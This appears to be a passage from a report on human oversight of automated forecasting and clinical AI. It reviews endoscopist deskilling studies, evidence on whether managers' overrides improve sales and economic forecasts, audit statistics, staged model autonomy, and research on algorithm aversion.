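Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a program in late 2021. The clinics then used the program on some dates and not others, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared these unassisted examinations with those from the three months before the program arrived. In the earlier examinations, the 19 doctors, who had each done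 more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the later ones, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients.

The decline remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex, but other differences may have contributed. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37 per cent of patients. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted in comments published by the Science Media Centre (2025) that the number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. The doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they were busier.

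*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also lists the published objections that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking and that two other measures showed no significant decline. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the main measure, but the study was too small to rule out chance, so this result is weak evidence against a loss of skill. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, did not change.

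A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. The table shows the percentage of colonoscopies in which they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
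|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| Six experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. Their apparent gain after the AI was removed almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctors did the examinations. Among all 13 doctors, six did worse at the end than at the beginning, five did better and two stayed about the same.

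The two studies do not directly contradict each other. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss may be temporary. The experienced Norwegians may also have had little to lose, because AI had never improved their results and they may not have relied on it. The trial could have missed a modest decline, especially among the less experienced doctors, some of whom did few examinations in the last phase.

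Learners face a separate risk of never acquiring the skill. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with unrestricted access to generative AI did better during practice but scored lower in an exam without it. This supports Bainbridge's concern about the operators who would replace those with manual experience. It does not show how much a planner learns from preparing forecasts by hand, or how quickly that knowledge fades.

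### Practice on past cases

Practice could help supervisors diagnose a failure, but it is unlikely to keep them watching for one. According to the 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it. The review also describes *automation bias*, in which people overlook a problem because the computer did not flag it, or follow the computer's advice when it is wrong. Training and instructions do not prevent this bias, which also occurs in teams. Having a second person read the exception report may therefore help less than it seems to.

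For diagnosis, Bainbridge recommended regular manual work or practice on a simulator, which can be quite basic if the operator does not need fast reactions. A trainer cannot simulate an unknown fault, but can choose a rare fault that the trainee has not seen and teach general ways to investigate it.

The distributor could have run such an exercise by doubling every sales figure in a copy of its system. The executive would have practised looking at the totals before the individual parts. The Parts Development Manager could have joined in, since he could not find the cause when the real problem occurred. Running the copy for another six simulated months would also have shown that the forecasts hardly adapted, and someone might have discovered the zero before the takeover.

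*Managing the Human Fallback* models the tradeoff in keeping people in practice. Involving a worker who is less accurate than the AI reduces output now but builds skill for later. Forecasters can avoid much of the lost output because their practice forecasts need not replace the ones the company uses. Practice forecasts still take staff time, and people need to see the outcomes to learn from them.

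### Workload limits and escalation rules

The flight-simulator results support giving a reviewer time with no competing duties. Limiting the length of the exception report is riskier. If the distributor's program had printed only the worst 300 parts each month, the report after the takeover would have looked normal, and the executive would have lost the only clue available. A shortened list therefore needs to show, at the top, the total number of exceptions and how many nobody has reviewed.

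An escalation rule could deal with the executive's silence. For the distributor, it might have worked like this:

1. Before printing the list, the program counts the exceptions and divides total sales by total forecasts.
2. If the count is more than twice its usual level, the program sends both figures to the executive, the Parts Development Manager and whoever maintains the model.
3. The manager decides that day whether to stop the automatic orders or scale them up while the others look for the cause.

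The executive would not have had to decide whether to report bad news about his own work. But escalation only helps if the people who receive the alarm know how to respond. Bainbridge noted that a supervisor who is out of practice cannot take over any better than the operator can. In Victoria, the manager did not understand the failure and the forecasts' designer was no longer under contract, so the third name on the list may matter most.

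The manager would learn to ignore the messages if there were too many false alarms, so the company should set the limit from its own past counts. The company also needs a lower limit, because if a data feed fails and the program has no errors to test, the count drops to zero and an alarm set only for high counts won't go off. Bainbridge accepted that some systems might need "alarms on alarms", though she warned that a mass of warning lights confuses people.

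Even a good alarm would have come too late to prevent the first shortages in Victoria, because the old stock ran out faster than new stock could arrive. Senior managers knew about the takeover before any sales figure reflected it. A rule requiring them to tell the forecasting staff about such plans would have given the company a chance to double its forecasts and orders in advance.

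## Whether people's changes improve business and economic forecasts: studies since 1986

If the Victorian distributor had doubled its forecasts on the day of the takeover, the change would obviously have improved them. Most overrides are based on weaker information, such as a hint from a customer or a manager's hopes for a sales promotion, so their value is less certain.

### Forecast value added

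*Forecast value added* is how much one step of the process changes accuracy compared with the forecast before that step. For an override, it is the size of the baseline's error minus the size of the overridden forecast's error, so a positive figure means the override helped. The table shows four car parts in one month.

| Part | Baseline | Override | Sales | Baseline error | Override error | Value added |
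|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake pads | 112 | 160 | 155 | 43 | 5 | 38 |
| Oil filters | 200 | 210 | 195 | 5 | 15 | −10 |
| Wiper blades | 80 | 95 | 78 | 2 | 17 | −15 |
| Headlamps | 60 | 45 | 48 | 12 | 3 | 9 |

The overrides reduced the average error per part from 15.5 units to 10, a gain of 5.5. But only two of the four changes helped, and the whole gain came from the brake pads. For the other three parts, the overrides raised the average error from 6.3 units to 11.7. A study therefore has to report how often changes help as well as how much they help.

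Measuring whether people's changes improve forecasts requires both the model's original forecasts and the final ones. A company that saved only the final forecasts could calculate their average error, but not whether people had reduced or increased it. Rerunning the model later is a poor substitute, because someone may have changed its settings or corrected its data since.

### Early studies of sales and the economy

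*Managerial intervention in forecasting* (Mathews and Diamantopoulos, 1986) compared a smoothing model's forecasts for 281 products with managers' revisions of those forecasts. The revisions improved more forecasts than they harmed and reduced both the size and the variability of the errors. There was some sign that they increased bias.

Revision can make forecast errors smaller but more biased. Suppose one product's baseline forecast is 20 units too high and another's is 20 units too low, and revision leaves both 10 units too high. The average size of the errors has halved, but the company will now overstock both products. Mathews and Diamantopoulos published three more studies of the same company by 1992. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, summarise all four studies as showing that revision tended to improve accuracy, sometimes only marginally,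 and to add bias.

Economists who forecast with models of a whole economy also adjust the results. In 1990 McNees, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, found that four well-known groups that made such adjustments had errors about 14 per cent smaller, on average, than a simple, unadjusted statistical model. But the groups' own models also differed from the statistical model, so their advantage might have come entirely from those models and not from judgement.

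McNees therefore obtained two sets of forecasts from each of four forecasters, not all of whom were from the groups in the first comparison. One set was what they had published, and the other was what the same model would have produced without their adjustments. The adjustments improved 62 per cent of the 841 forecasts for the next quarter.

| What they forecast | Share of forecasts improved |
|---|---|
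| Short-term interest rates | 90% |
| Consumer prices | 76% |
| Unemployment rate | 60% |
| Real gross national product | 55% |
| Change in business inventories | 46% |
| Imports | 36% |

The differences suggest that the forecasters' advantage came from having more recent data. The models used quarterly data, but a forecaster could look up current interest rates. Few reliable current figures were available for imports and inventories, and the forecasters would have done better to leave the model's forecasts of those alone. This explanation doesn't fit corporate profits, because adjustments improved 74 per cent of those forecasts even though profit figures come out late.

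Overall, adjustments helped less further ahead, as would be expected if current data were the forecasters' main advantage. They reduced the average error for 18 of 21 variables one quarter ahead, but for only 11 eight quarters ahead. However, two of the four forecasters accounted for the whole decline. The other two improved their long-range forecasts at least as often as their short-range ones.

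McNees also checked whether the adjustments were the right size by dividing each one by the model error it was meant to correct. Suppose the model forecasts growth of 2 per cent and actual growth is 3 per cent. A forecaster who publishes 2.6 per cent has a ratio of 0.6, and one who publishes 3.5 per cent has a ratio of 1.5. Both have improved the forecast. One who publishes 4.5 per cent has a ratio of 2.5 and has made it worse.

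| Ratio | Meaning | Share of adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Wrong direction | 26% |
| 0 to 1 | Right direction, too small | 46% |
| 1 to 2 | Too large, but still an improvement | 17% |
| Above 2 | So large that it did harm | 11% |

McNees concluded that the forecasters were too aggressive, since a smaller change would have been better in 54 per cent of cases, including those where the change was in the wrong direction. When forecasters got the direction right, their changes were more often too small than too large.

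But forecasters can't tell in advance which of their changes are in the wrong direction, so a general rule has to allow for those mistakes. For each forecaster and variable, McNees calculated what single fraction of every adjustment the forecaster should have kept to get the smallest squared errors. Most of these fractions were below 1. Among those that differed noticeably from 1 by a very lenient test, 32 were lower and 13 were higher.

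The 841 forecasts also provide less evidence than 841 independent forecasts would, because they cover only about three years and one surprise in the economy can affect the forecasts of many variables at once.

### Four British companies

The best-known company study is *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009). The researchers collected forecasts from three manufacturers and a retailer, observed the forecasting process and talked to the forecasters. According to the paper's 2006 version, most of the sample dates from 2004 and 2005.

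| Company | Forecasts | Share changed |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceuticals | 5,165 | 63% |
| Food | 2,360 | 92% |
| Household cleaning products | 2,803 | 61% |
| Retailer, first product group | 12,400 | 14% |
| Retailer, second product group | 43,340 | 8% |

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, give almost the same shares, 91 per cent for the food manufacturer and about 8 per cent for the retailer. They also report that the companies changed 75 per cent of their forecasts on average. This average describes the manufacturers better than the whole sample. Most of the forecasts came from the retailer, so people changed only 19 per cent of all forecasts.

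The retailer probably changed so few forecasts because its forecasters had little time. Four people were responsible for more than 26,000 forecasts a week. If they each worked 40 hours and did nothing else, they had about 22 seconds per forecast.

At the manufacturers, people's changes reduced the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) by 3.6 percentage points. MAPE is the average size of the errors, each as a percentage of actual sales. Large changes tended to help, while small ones made little difference and sometimes did harm. Lowering forecasts helped much more than raising them. Fildes and Goodwin calculated that if the manufacturers had allowed only downward changes, people's changes would have reduced the MAPE by more than 20 percentage points.

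Small changes add little, since raising a forecast by 2 per cent can't remove an error of 30 per cent. Fildes and Goodwin attribute the success of large changes to the nerve they require. Senior managers will notice if someone halves a forecast and turns out to be wrong, so a forecaster is likely to do it only with good information, such as news that a big customer has left. A forecaster who has heard only a rumour may hedge with a small change.

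The manufacturers' increases failed partly because more than a third of them should have been reductions. Changing a forecast in the wrong direction always makes it worse. For example, if the baseline is 600 units and the company sells 580, raising the forecast to 650 adds to the error. The researchers found no evidence that forecasters had correctly expected a promotion to raise sales but got the month wrong. They thought optimism was the most likely cause.

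The manufacturers' increases were also larger than their reductions. The median increase was 20 per cent of the baseline and the mean was 58 per cent, so a minority must have been very large. The median reduction was 14 per cent and the mean was 22 per cent. Unlike increases, reductions can't exceed 100 per cent of the baseline.

### How the error measure affects the verdict

Percentage errors make upward changes to a forecast look worse than they are. Suppose the baseline forecast is always 100 units and sales are either 50 or 150. One forecaster always raises the forecast by 50 units, another always lowers it by 50, and each is right half the time.

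| Change | Sales | Error in units | Error as a percentage of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 150 | 150 | 50 → 0 | 33% → 0% |
| Up to 150 | 50 | 50 → 100 | 100% → 200% |
| Down to 50 | 50 | 50 → 0 | 100% → 0% |
| Down to 50 | 150 | 50 → 100 | 33% → 67% |

Neither forecaster changes the average error measured in units. In percentages, the one who always raises the forecast increases the average error from 67 to 100 per cent, and the one who always lowers it reduces the error to 33 per cent. The two are equally good at guessing, but the same error in units is a larger percentage when sales turn out to be low, which is when a high forecast is furthest off.

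In *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, Davydenko and Fildes (2013) showed that many existing error measures are unsuitable for judging changes to forecasts of individual products. An earlier working paper, *Measuring the Accuracy of Judgmental Adjustments to SKU-level Demand Forecasts*, explains that outliers and the many products with low sales distort percentage errors. (An SKU, or stock-keeping unit, is a single product line.) If a company forecasts sales of 20 units and sells 2, the error is 900 per cent, which can outweigh dozens of good forecasts in the average.

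Dividing each product's error by that of a benchmark avoids this, but taking the ordinary average of the ratios favours the benchmark. Suppose an override halves the error for one product and doubles it for another. The ratios, 0.5 and 2, average 1.25, which suggests that overriding made the forecasts 25 per cent worse. Their geometric mean, the square root of 0.5 × 2, is 1, which indicates no overall change. The working paper shows that a popular measure, the mean absolute scaled error, has this bias.

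Much of the 20-point gain from banning increases may therefore come from measuring errors as percentages. However, Fildes and colleagues also found that increases went in the wrong direction more often than reductions, and that finding does not depend on the error measure. There is still a case against increases, but it is weaker than the MAPE results suggest.

### When people replace the model's forecast

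A person who overrides a forecast may not have started from the model at all. Fildes and Goodwin (2020) examined this in *Stability and innovation in the use of forecasting systems*, at the pharmaceutical company they followed for fifteen years. It was probably the same pharmaceutical company as in the four-company study, since the company in each study held 17 forecast meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of managers' time.

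Managers there believed they relied heavily on their forecasting software. In practice, logistics managers often chose a short stretch of past sales, let the software fit a trend line to it, and then dragged the line with a mouse until it looked right. They called the result the baseline. At monthly meetings, managers changed many of these baselines again, supposedly to add news about the market.

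Nobody had kept the software's original forecasts, so Fildes and Goodwin simulated them with another program. They could then estimate the value each step added in a sample of 3,264 forecasts.

| Step | Forecasts compared | Median error before | Median error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics managers redraw the baseline | The 37.7% that the meetings left alone | 11.7% | 12.0% |
| The meeting changes the baseline | The other 62.3% | 17.3% | 14.3% |

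Redrawing the baselines took work but did not improve the forecasts. The changes made at the meetings reduced the median error by 3 points, but only 51.3 per cent of them improved the forecast, so the gains must have been larger than the losses. Larger changes were again more likely to help. More than 58 per cent of the largest quarter of changes improved the forecast, compared with fewer than 45 per cent of the smallest quarter.

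The estimate for the redrawn baselines is uncertain because the simulation had only two years of sales data. The real software might have done better or worse. The meetings covered about 350 products and took 14 minutes of managers' time per product each month. The company had no evidence that the improvement was worth that time.

Studies by Philip Hans Franses and Rianne Legerstee, summarised in *Do Experts incorporate Statistical Model Forecasts and should they?* (Legerstee, Franses and Paap, 2011), gave a less favourable result. At best, managers' changes did not make the forecasts less accurate, and often the model alone was more accurate. Later work found similar results for a range of forecast horizons.

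Franses and Legerstee also estimated how closely the experts followed the model, using sales forecasts for individual products:

expert's forecast = a + b × model's forecast + expert's own view

The coefficient b measures how much an expert's forecast changes when the model's forecast changes by one unit. It is close to 1 for an expert who accepts the model's forecast and only adds news. The average was about 0.4, so when the model's forecast rose by 100 units, the experts raised theirs by only about 40. In a questionnaire, half of the managers who replied said they did not rely on the model's forecast when making their own.

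Even 0.4 may exaggerate the model's influence. Managers said they took recent sales into account, although they knew the model already included them. An expert who never looked at the model's forecast could therefore seem to follow it, because both forecasts would reflect the same sales figures. An expert who starts from the model's forecast and then adjusts it for recent sales counts those sales twice.

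Such habits may explain part of the difference from the British manufacturers, where people's changes improved accuracy on average. People are worse than models at forecasting trends and seasonal patterns, and someone who replaces the model has to forecast these as well as the effect of any news.

### Why people change forecasts

The best-supported explanation for why some changes help is that forecasters have information that isn't in the model. This fits McNees's results for interest rates and the success of large changes to company forecasts. But the size of a change is only a rough sign of good information. At the pharmaceutical company, about four in ten of the largest changes failed to improve the forecast.

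People's optimism would explain why they so often raise forecasts that they should have lowered. It should also make them cut too little when the news is bad. But some of what looks like optimism is deliberate. Managers who fear running out of stock may raise a forecast above what they expect to sell.

**Forecasters can gain from biased forecasts.** Fildes and colleagues cite a survey of one multinational in which 92 per cent of forecasters thought that office politics influenced their forecasts. Politics can lower forecasts as well as raise them. In an American survey, 70 per cent preferred to forecast too low, whereas a British survey found no preference either way. A sales manager whose bonus depends on beating the forecast has a reason to keep it low, and one who wants plenty of stock has a reason to raise it. Correcting every department's forecasts for optimism could therefore make some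 of them worse.

**They see patterns in noise.** At the pharmaceutical company, the researchers heard managers in a meeting about a human medicine look for a reason for every movement in the past three months. One said November was high because wholesalers always stocked up then, and added, "Having said that we didn't last year, did we?" If the managers would have found an explanation for any outcome, their explanation is not a reason to change the next forecast.

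The forecasters in the four companies also distrusted older data. In one company they never used more than three years of sales because "back then the trends were different", and some fitted their models to only six months. Fildes and Goodwin found no evidence that anyone had tested this belief. A model fitted to six months of data can't capture a yearly seasonal pattern, so its forecasts get worse and people have more reason to override them.

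**Managers want to look useful.** A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that managers changed more forecasts at the beginning of a meeting than at the end, when they were tired and felt they had done enough. This is only an anecdote, and the same pattern would appear if meetings began with the most important products. The evidence that managers valued the chance to intervene is stronger. The pharmaceutical company's staff particularly liked how easily they could change the software's forecasts, and Fildes and Goodwin observed that product managers gained prestige by showing their expertise at the meetings.

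These motives can reinforce one another. A product manager with real news about a competitor may also be too hopeful about what it means and be glad to explain it to colleagues. The manager would record only the news as the reason for changing the forecast. Companies usually failed to record even that. In a survey, 69 per cent claimed to record their reasons, but none of the four that the researchers visited did so effectively.

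### Choosing which forecasts to change

A company could use a program to check each override before accepting it. In a master's project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Baker studied 703 overrides at a sporting goods retailer and found much the same pattern as in Britain. The smallest quarter of changes had little effect on accuracy, larger reductions tended to improve it, and larger increases made it worse. Baker attributes many of the increases to pressure for the forecast to match the company's financial targets.

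Baker then trained several machine-learning programs to predict which overrides would improve the forecast. One input was the size of the override relative to the random variation in the product's sales. A change of 20 units is large if sales normally vary by 5 units around their trend and seasonal pattern, but not if they vary by 40. The programs also used the baseline forecast's past accuracy, because an accurate forecast is hard to improve. Whether the override raised or lowered the forecast also mattered.

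The predictions of whether an override would add value were right about 80 per cent of the time. That figure means little without knowing what share of overrides added value. If only 20 per cent did, a program that rejected every override would also be right 80 per cent of the time. Rejecting an override may also be the wrong response to a warning. Baker suggests asking the forecaster to justify the override, so that a forecaster with unusual but real information can explain it.

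Much of the field evidence is also old. The British manufacturers' data are about twenty years old, and their baseline forecasts came from simple methods that didn't account for promotions. If a newer model already allows for a promotion, a planner who raises the forecast for the same promotion counts its effect twice. These studies can't show how often this happens now, or whether people have become more selective about which forecasts they change as the models have improved.

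A second MIT thesis, *Human-Machine Teaming for Intelligent Demand Planning* (Ma, 2020), uses somewhat newer data, from the first twelve weeks of 2020. It compares four methods of forecasting orders from one of a consumer goods company's largest online customers in China. The new system combined the company's national forecast with one from the customer. Ma reports that the company assigned products to the four methods at random. The table gives Ma's estimates of the average results, adjusted for differences in price, turnover and type of product.

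| Arrangement | Records | Two-week forecast error | Customer's stock, in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| People plan by hand | 1,281 | 165% | 1,277 |
| The program does every step | 873 | 66% | 511 |
| People can intervene in two steps | 746 | 60% | 381 |
| People can intervene in every step | 288 | 82% | 680 |

In the limited arrangement, planners could change the customer's expected share of national sales and the weight of each of the two forecasts. They might do this if they knew about a regional promotion, for example. In the last arrangement, they could also select or alter the customer's data and change the final forecast.

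The people planning by hand did not use the customer's forecast, because processing it for so many products would have taken too long. Better information may therefore account for much of the improvement under the other arrangements, so the gap between them and planning by hand is not a fair measure of what automation achieved.

Comparing the three automated arrangements is more useful, though their accuracy differs less clearly than Ma's conclusions suggest. The difference in two-week error between full delegation and limited intervention could easily be due to chance, and there is only weak evidence that intervening at every step increased that error. Over thirteen weeks, the three had no detectable difference in accuracy.

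The differences in stock were clearer. Limited intervention left the customer with a quarter less stock than full delegation, and intervention at every step left it with a third more. Sales did not differ significantly, so there is no sign that the lower stock reduced them. But these results come from one company and one customer, while Covid-19 was disrupting trade in China.

In 2016 a central team at the pharmaceutical company introduced a program that generated the baselines automatically. By 2020 the team was introducing a different limit on overrides, under which local staff should change forecasts only for products where their past changes had improved them. Because the rule uses each product's own record, it is sensitive to luck. If every change to the monthly forecasts for all 350 products were equally likely to improve or worsen the forecast, about 68 products would still show an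 improvement in at least eight months out of twelve.

The company would then allow changes to those 68 products for no good reason. It could reduce this risk by using a longer record or grouping similar products. For the remaining products, it would also need to let staff record trial overrides that it didn't use, so that it could discover whether someone had started to receive useful information.

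### Accuracy and profit

Fildes and Goodwin found that forecasters at the retailer in the four-company study were often estimating how much stock the shops needed so that they would rarely run out, rather than predicting sales. Judged as sales forecasters, they seemed by far the worst in the study. Their increases raised the MAPE from 32 to 65 per cent, and 83 per cent of the increases were either too large or in the wrong direction.

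A less accurate forecast of this kind can be more profitable. Suppose sales of a product are equally likely to be 400, 500 or 600 units, each unsold unit costs £1 and each missed sale costs £9. A shop that forecasts and stocks 500 units has an average error of 67 units and an average cost of £333. If someone raises the figure to 600, the average error rises to 100 units, but the average cost falls to £100.

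That does not prove the retailer's changes were profitable. It had never worked out what risk of running out of stock was worth accepting, or checked whether its changes left it with too much. It also called the changed figures forecasts, so other managers could mistake them for expected sales. Fildes and Goodwin recommend forecasting the most likely sales first and then adding stock as a separate step. The company can then separately measure how people's changes affect the forecast and how they affect costs.

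Supermarket managers may also have goals that a stock program does not include. Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, studied five stores whose managers could change the program's suggested orders. The managers regularly moved orders from busy days to quieter ones. The program did not account for the work of unpacking goods and filling shelves, so a change that looked like an error by the program's measures could still save the store money. The researchers proposed building the managers' reasoning into the program, which would make many of these changes unnecessary.

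Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) measured profit directly in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools*. At a retailer of replacement car parts, they compared results when merchants could and could not override a program's stock decisions. The overrides reduced profitability by almost 6 per cent overall, but increased it for parts at the growth stage of their life cycle, where past sales are a poor guide and a merchant's knowledge of the market is more useful.

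## When reliance on a model is justified, and when people actually rely on it

The merchants at the car-parts retailer lowered profit by overriding the program on most products, so the company would have profited from their relying on it more. Reliance on a model is *warranted trust* when the model's measured record supports it, however much people feel they trust the model. People can mistake a shrinking exception report for such a record, because fewer flagged forecasts seem to mean fewer mistakes.

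### What a falling count can mean

The count can fall because the model has improved, someone has raised the threshold, the market is calmer, or the alarm has stopped detecting faults. The table applies each explanation to the earlier example of 60,000 forecasts. In that example, 600 forecasts were faulty, and the alarm flagged 80 per cent of those and 2 per cent of the sound ones.

| What happened | Lines on the report | Faults flagged | Faults missed |
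|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,668 | 480 | 120 |
| A better model leaves 60 faults | 1,247 | 48 | 12 |
| A calm month brings only 60 faults | 1,247 | 48 | 12 |
| The threshold rises from 2.05 to 2.215 standard deviations | 1,247 | 452 | 148 |
| The alarm catches only 8 per cent of 600 faults | 1,236 | 48 | 552 |

The last row could describe a company whose forecasts have adapted to corrupted sales data.

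A manager can recognise the higher threshold, because someone must have changed the setting and 36 per cent of the flags now mark real faults. But the better model and the failing alarm produce almost the same report, each with 48 real faults among more than 1,200 lines. They differ in the forecasts that nobody reviews, which contain 12 faults with the better model and 552 with the failing alarm.

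Staff could probably tell whether the alarm was failing or the model had improved by auditing a random sample of those unflagged forecasts. With a sample of 300, they would have a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one fault if the alarm was failing, but only a 6 per cent chance if the model had improved.

The audit can't show whether the new model is better or the month was calm, because either could result in 12 missed faults. To find out, the company could keep running the old model on the same data. If the old model's faults have also become rarer, the market probably explains the change. The company could also test the new model on a difficult past period.

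### How much an audit of 300 can rule out

Suppose the 300 audited forecasts contain no fault. If a proportion p of the unflagged forecasts is faulty, the chance that 300 random draws miss every fault is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1 per cent

When an audit finds no faults, dividing 3 by the number of forecasts audited gives an approximate 95% upper limit on the fault rate. The table rounds the number of unflagged forecasts to 60,000, so a clean audit of 300 is still compatible with about 600 faults among them.

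| Forecasts audited | Faults found | Upper bound on the fault rate | Faults that could remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 600 |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% | 940 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.3% | 180 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 60 |

At ten minutes each, 300 checks take 50 hours and 3,000 take 500. Random audits alone may take too much time for an organisation that can tolerate very few faults.

The calculation is valid only if the 300 cases are independent. If staff audit the same 30 products for ten months, they have 300 forecasts but perhaps only 30 independent cases, since a product with sound data in March probably has sound data in April. With 30 independent cases, the upper bound is almost 10 per cent.

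For an audit to justify relying on a model, conditions also have to stay the same. An audit of summer forecasts is weak evidence of how accurate Christmas forecasts will be, and a new model or data feed makes old results less relevant. A takeover like the one in Victoria can spoil thousands of forecasts at once, even if last month's audit found no errors.

Finally, the auditors have to recognise the faults in the forecasts they check. If they recognise only 60 per cent of faults, the upper bound rises from 1 per cent to about 1.7 per cent. The company can estimate the percentage they recognise by hiding some forecasts with known faults among those it gives them.

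The overall fault rate can be low even when a small group of products has a high one. If 2,000 of the 60,000 parts are expensive, a random sample of 300 will contain about ten of them. The company would need to audit the expensive parts separately to learn much about their fault rate.

### Widening and withdrawing a model's autonomy

A company could use its audit results to decide how much people should review. The following rule is an illustration, with limits chosen for this example:

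1. At first, people review every forecast in a product group, and the company saves both the baseline and the reviewed forecast. After six months, it moves the group to the next stage if review has not made the forecasts more accurate.
2. People then review only the flagged forecasts, and they also audit 300 unflagged ones each quarter. The company moves the group on if four audits in a row find no more than two faults in total, which puts the upper bound at about 0.5 per cent.
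3. In the last stage, people stop reviewing individual flags. They continue the audits, watch the totals and repair the model.
4. The group goes back one stage as soon as a single audit finds three or more faults. It also goes back if someone replaces the model or the company learns of an event that the data do not yet reflect.

The limit of three in the last step rarely causes a false alarm. If the true fault rate is 0.1 per cent, an audit of 300 will find three or more faults only about 0.4 per cent of the time. If the rate rises to 2 per cent, the audit will find that many about 94 per cent of the time. At 1 per cent, the chance is only about 58 per cent, so the company could need two or three quarters to notice.

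The rule increases a model's autonomy slowly but removes it quickly, because a year of evidence can become irrelevant in a day. Removing it only helps if the company still has people with the time and knowledge to review the forecasts.

To justify relying on a model, the company needs to know both its fault rate and whether people would do better, so the first stage compares the model's forecasts with people's. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) summarises a theoretical result by de Véricourt and Gurkan that an analyst who can override a program but never deliberately tests it may never learn which of the two is more accurate. Sales forecasters can learn this more easily because the sales figure usually shows how well both forecasts would have done.

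### Abandoning a model after seeing it err

People may not rely on the better forecaster even after seeing its record. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested this in five studies with 361, 206, 410, 1,036 and 354 participants.

In the first study, participants acted as university admissions officers. They received eight facts, such as test scores and work experience, about each of several real business students and predicted how the student had ranked against classmates. One group first made 15 practice forecasts and saw its own results alongside those of a statistical model. A second group saw only the model's results, a third saw only its own, and a fourth skipped the practice. Participants then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students. They would earn a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of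 the student's actual rank.

The model was the better choice because its average error was 22.1 percentiles, compared with 26.6 for the participants. Yet participants who had seen the model's results were much less likely to choose it than those who had not. Across the five studies, 83 per cent of the participants who saw both the model's results and a person's saw the model do better, and even they were less willing to choose it.

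Two of the studies used a different task, asking online participants to rank American states by their number of departing airline passengers. The model's average error was about half the participants'. People who had seen both records still avoided the model more than those who had not seen the model's results, but the difference was smaller. The paper's test statistics imply a correlation between seeing both records and rejecting the model of about 0.38 in the first student study, but 0.12 and 0.15 in the airline studies. For the second airline study, Dietvorst and colleagues repeated the first exactly, with more participants, because some of their earlier, similar experiments had given weaker results.

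In the last study, participants chose between the model and another person's forecasts of the business students. Again, seeing the model err made them less willing to use it, so pride in their own forecasts can't be the whole explanation. But they were generally more willing to choose the model over someone else than participants in the first study were to choose it over themselves.

The researchers also asked participants to rate their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5. The table compares people who had no practice with people who saw only that forecaster's results.

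| Task and human forecaster | Model, before → after seeing results | Person, before → after seeing results |
|---|---|---|
| Students, participant's own forecasts | 3.04 → 2.49 | 2.70 → 2.47 |
| Airlines, participant's own forecasts (larger study) | 3.75 → 3.34 | 2.92 → 2.78 |
| Students, another person's forecasts | 3.30 → 2.86 | 3.11 → 2.79 |

People lost more confidence in the model than in the person, even though the person made larger errors. The contrast is weaker in the last row, where confidence in the other person also clearly fell.

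Participants had reason to lose some confidence in the model, since the instructions had described it as sophisticated and its average error of 22 percentiles may have disappointed them. But they were wrong to treat that disappointment as a reason to choose the person, whose errors were larger. Most participants who were equally confident in the model and the person still chose the person.

In the second study, where everyone saw both records, participants were less likely to choose the model if they earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles. The easier target made them more confident in their own forecasts but hardly changed their confidence in the model.

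Supervising by exception could make this reaction worse. A planner who sees only flagged forecasts sees mostly the model's largest errors and few of its good forecasts. If seeing a model err lowers people's confidence in it, each exception report gives them another reason to distrust it. Printing the results of random audits at the top of the report would give planners a more representative view of the model's accuracy.

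### When people prefer the algorithm

Experiments on advice have produced conflicting results. In *The relative influence of advice from human experts and statistical methods*, Önkal, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) gave two groups the same advice about future stock prices. They told one group it came from a human expert and the other that it came from a statistical method. Participants gave the advice more weight when they thought it came from an expert.

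In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found instead that people followed the same advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm. In a series of experiments, participants estimated quantities from pictures or forecast the popularity of songs and whether two people would be attracted to each other. The preference for the algorithm weakened when people had to choose between its estimate and their own. Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

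Part of the disagreement may come from who the human adviser was. Önkal's participants compared a statistical method with an expert, whose advice reasonably deserves more weight than an ordinary person's.

The studies also differed in participants' experience with the algorithm. Participants in Logg's experiments generally had not seen it make mistakes. In the 2015 studies, participants without that experience were also more confident in the model than in the human forecaster. The two sets of results are therefore more consistent than the papers' titles suggest. People may trust an algorithm at first and lose that trust once they see its errors.

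A person who takes advice can also move partway towards it, whereas participants in the 2015 studies had to accept or reject the model for the whole set of paid forecasts. Planners' situation is usually closer to taking advice, because they can change a forecast by any amount.

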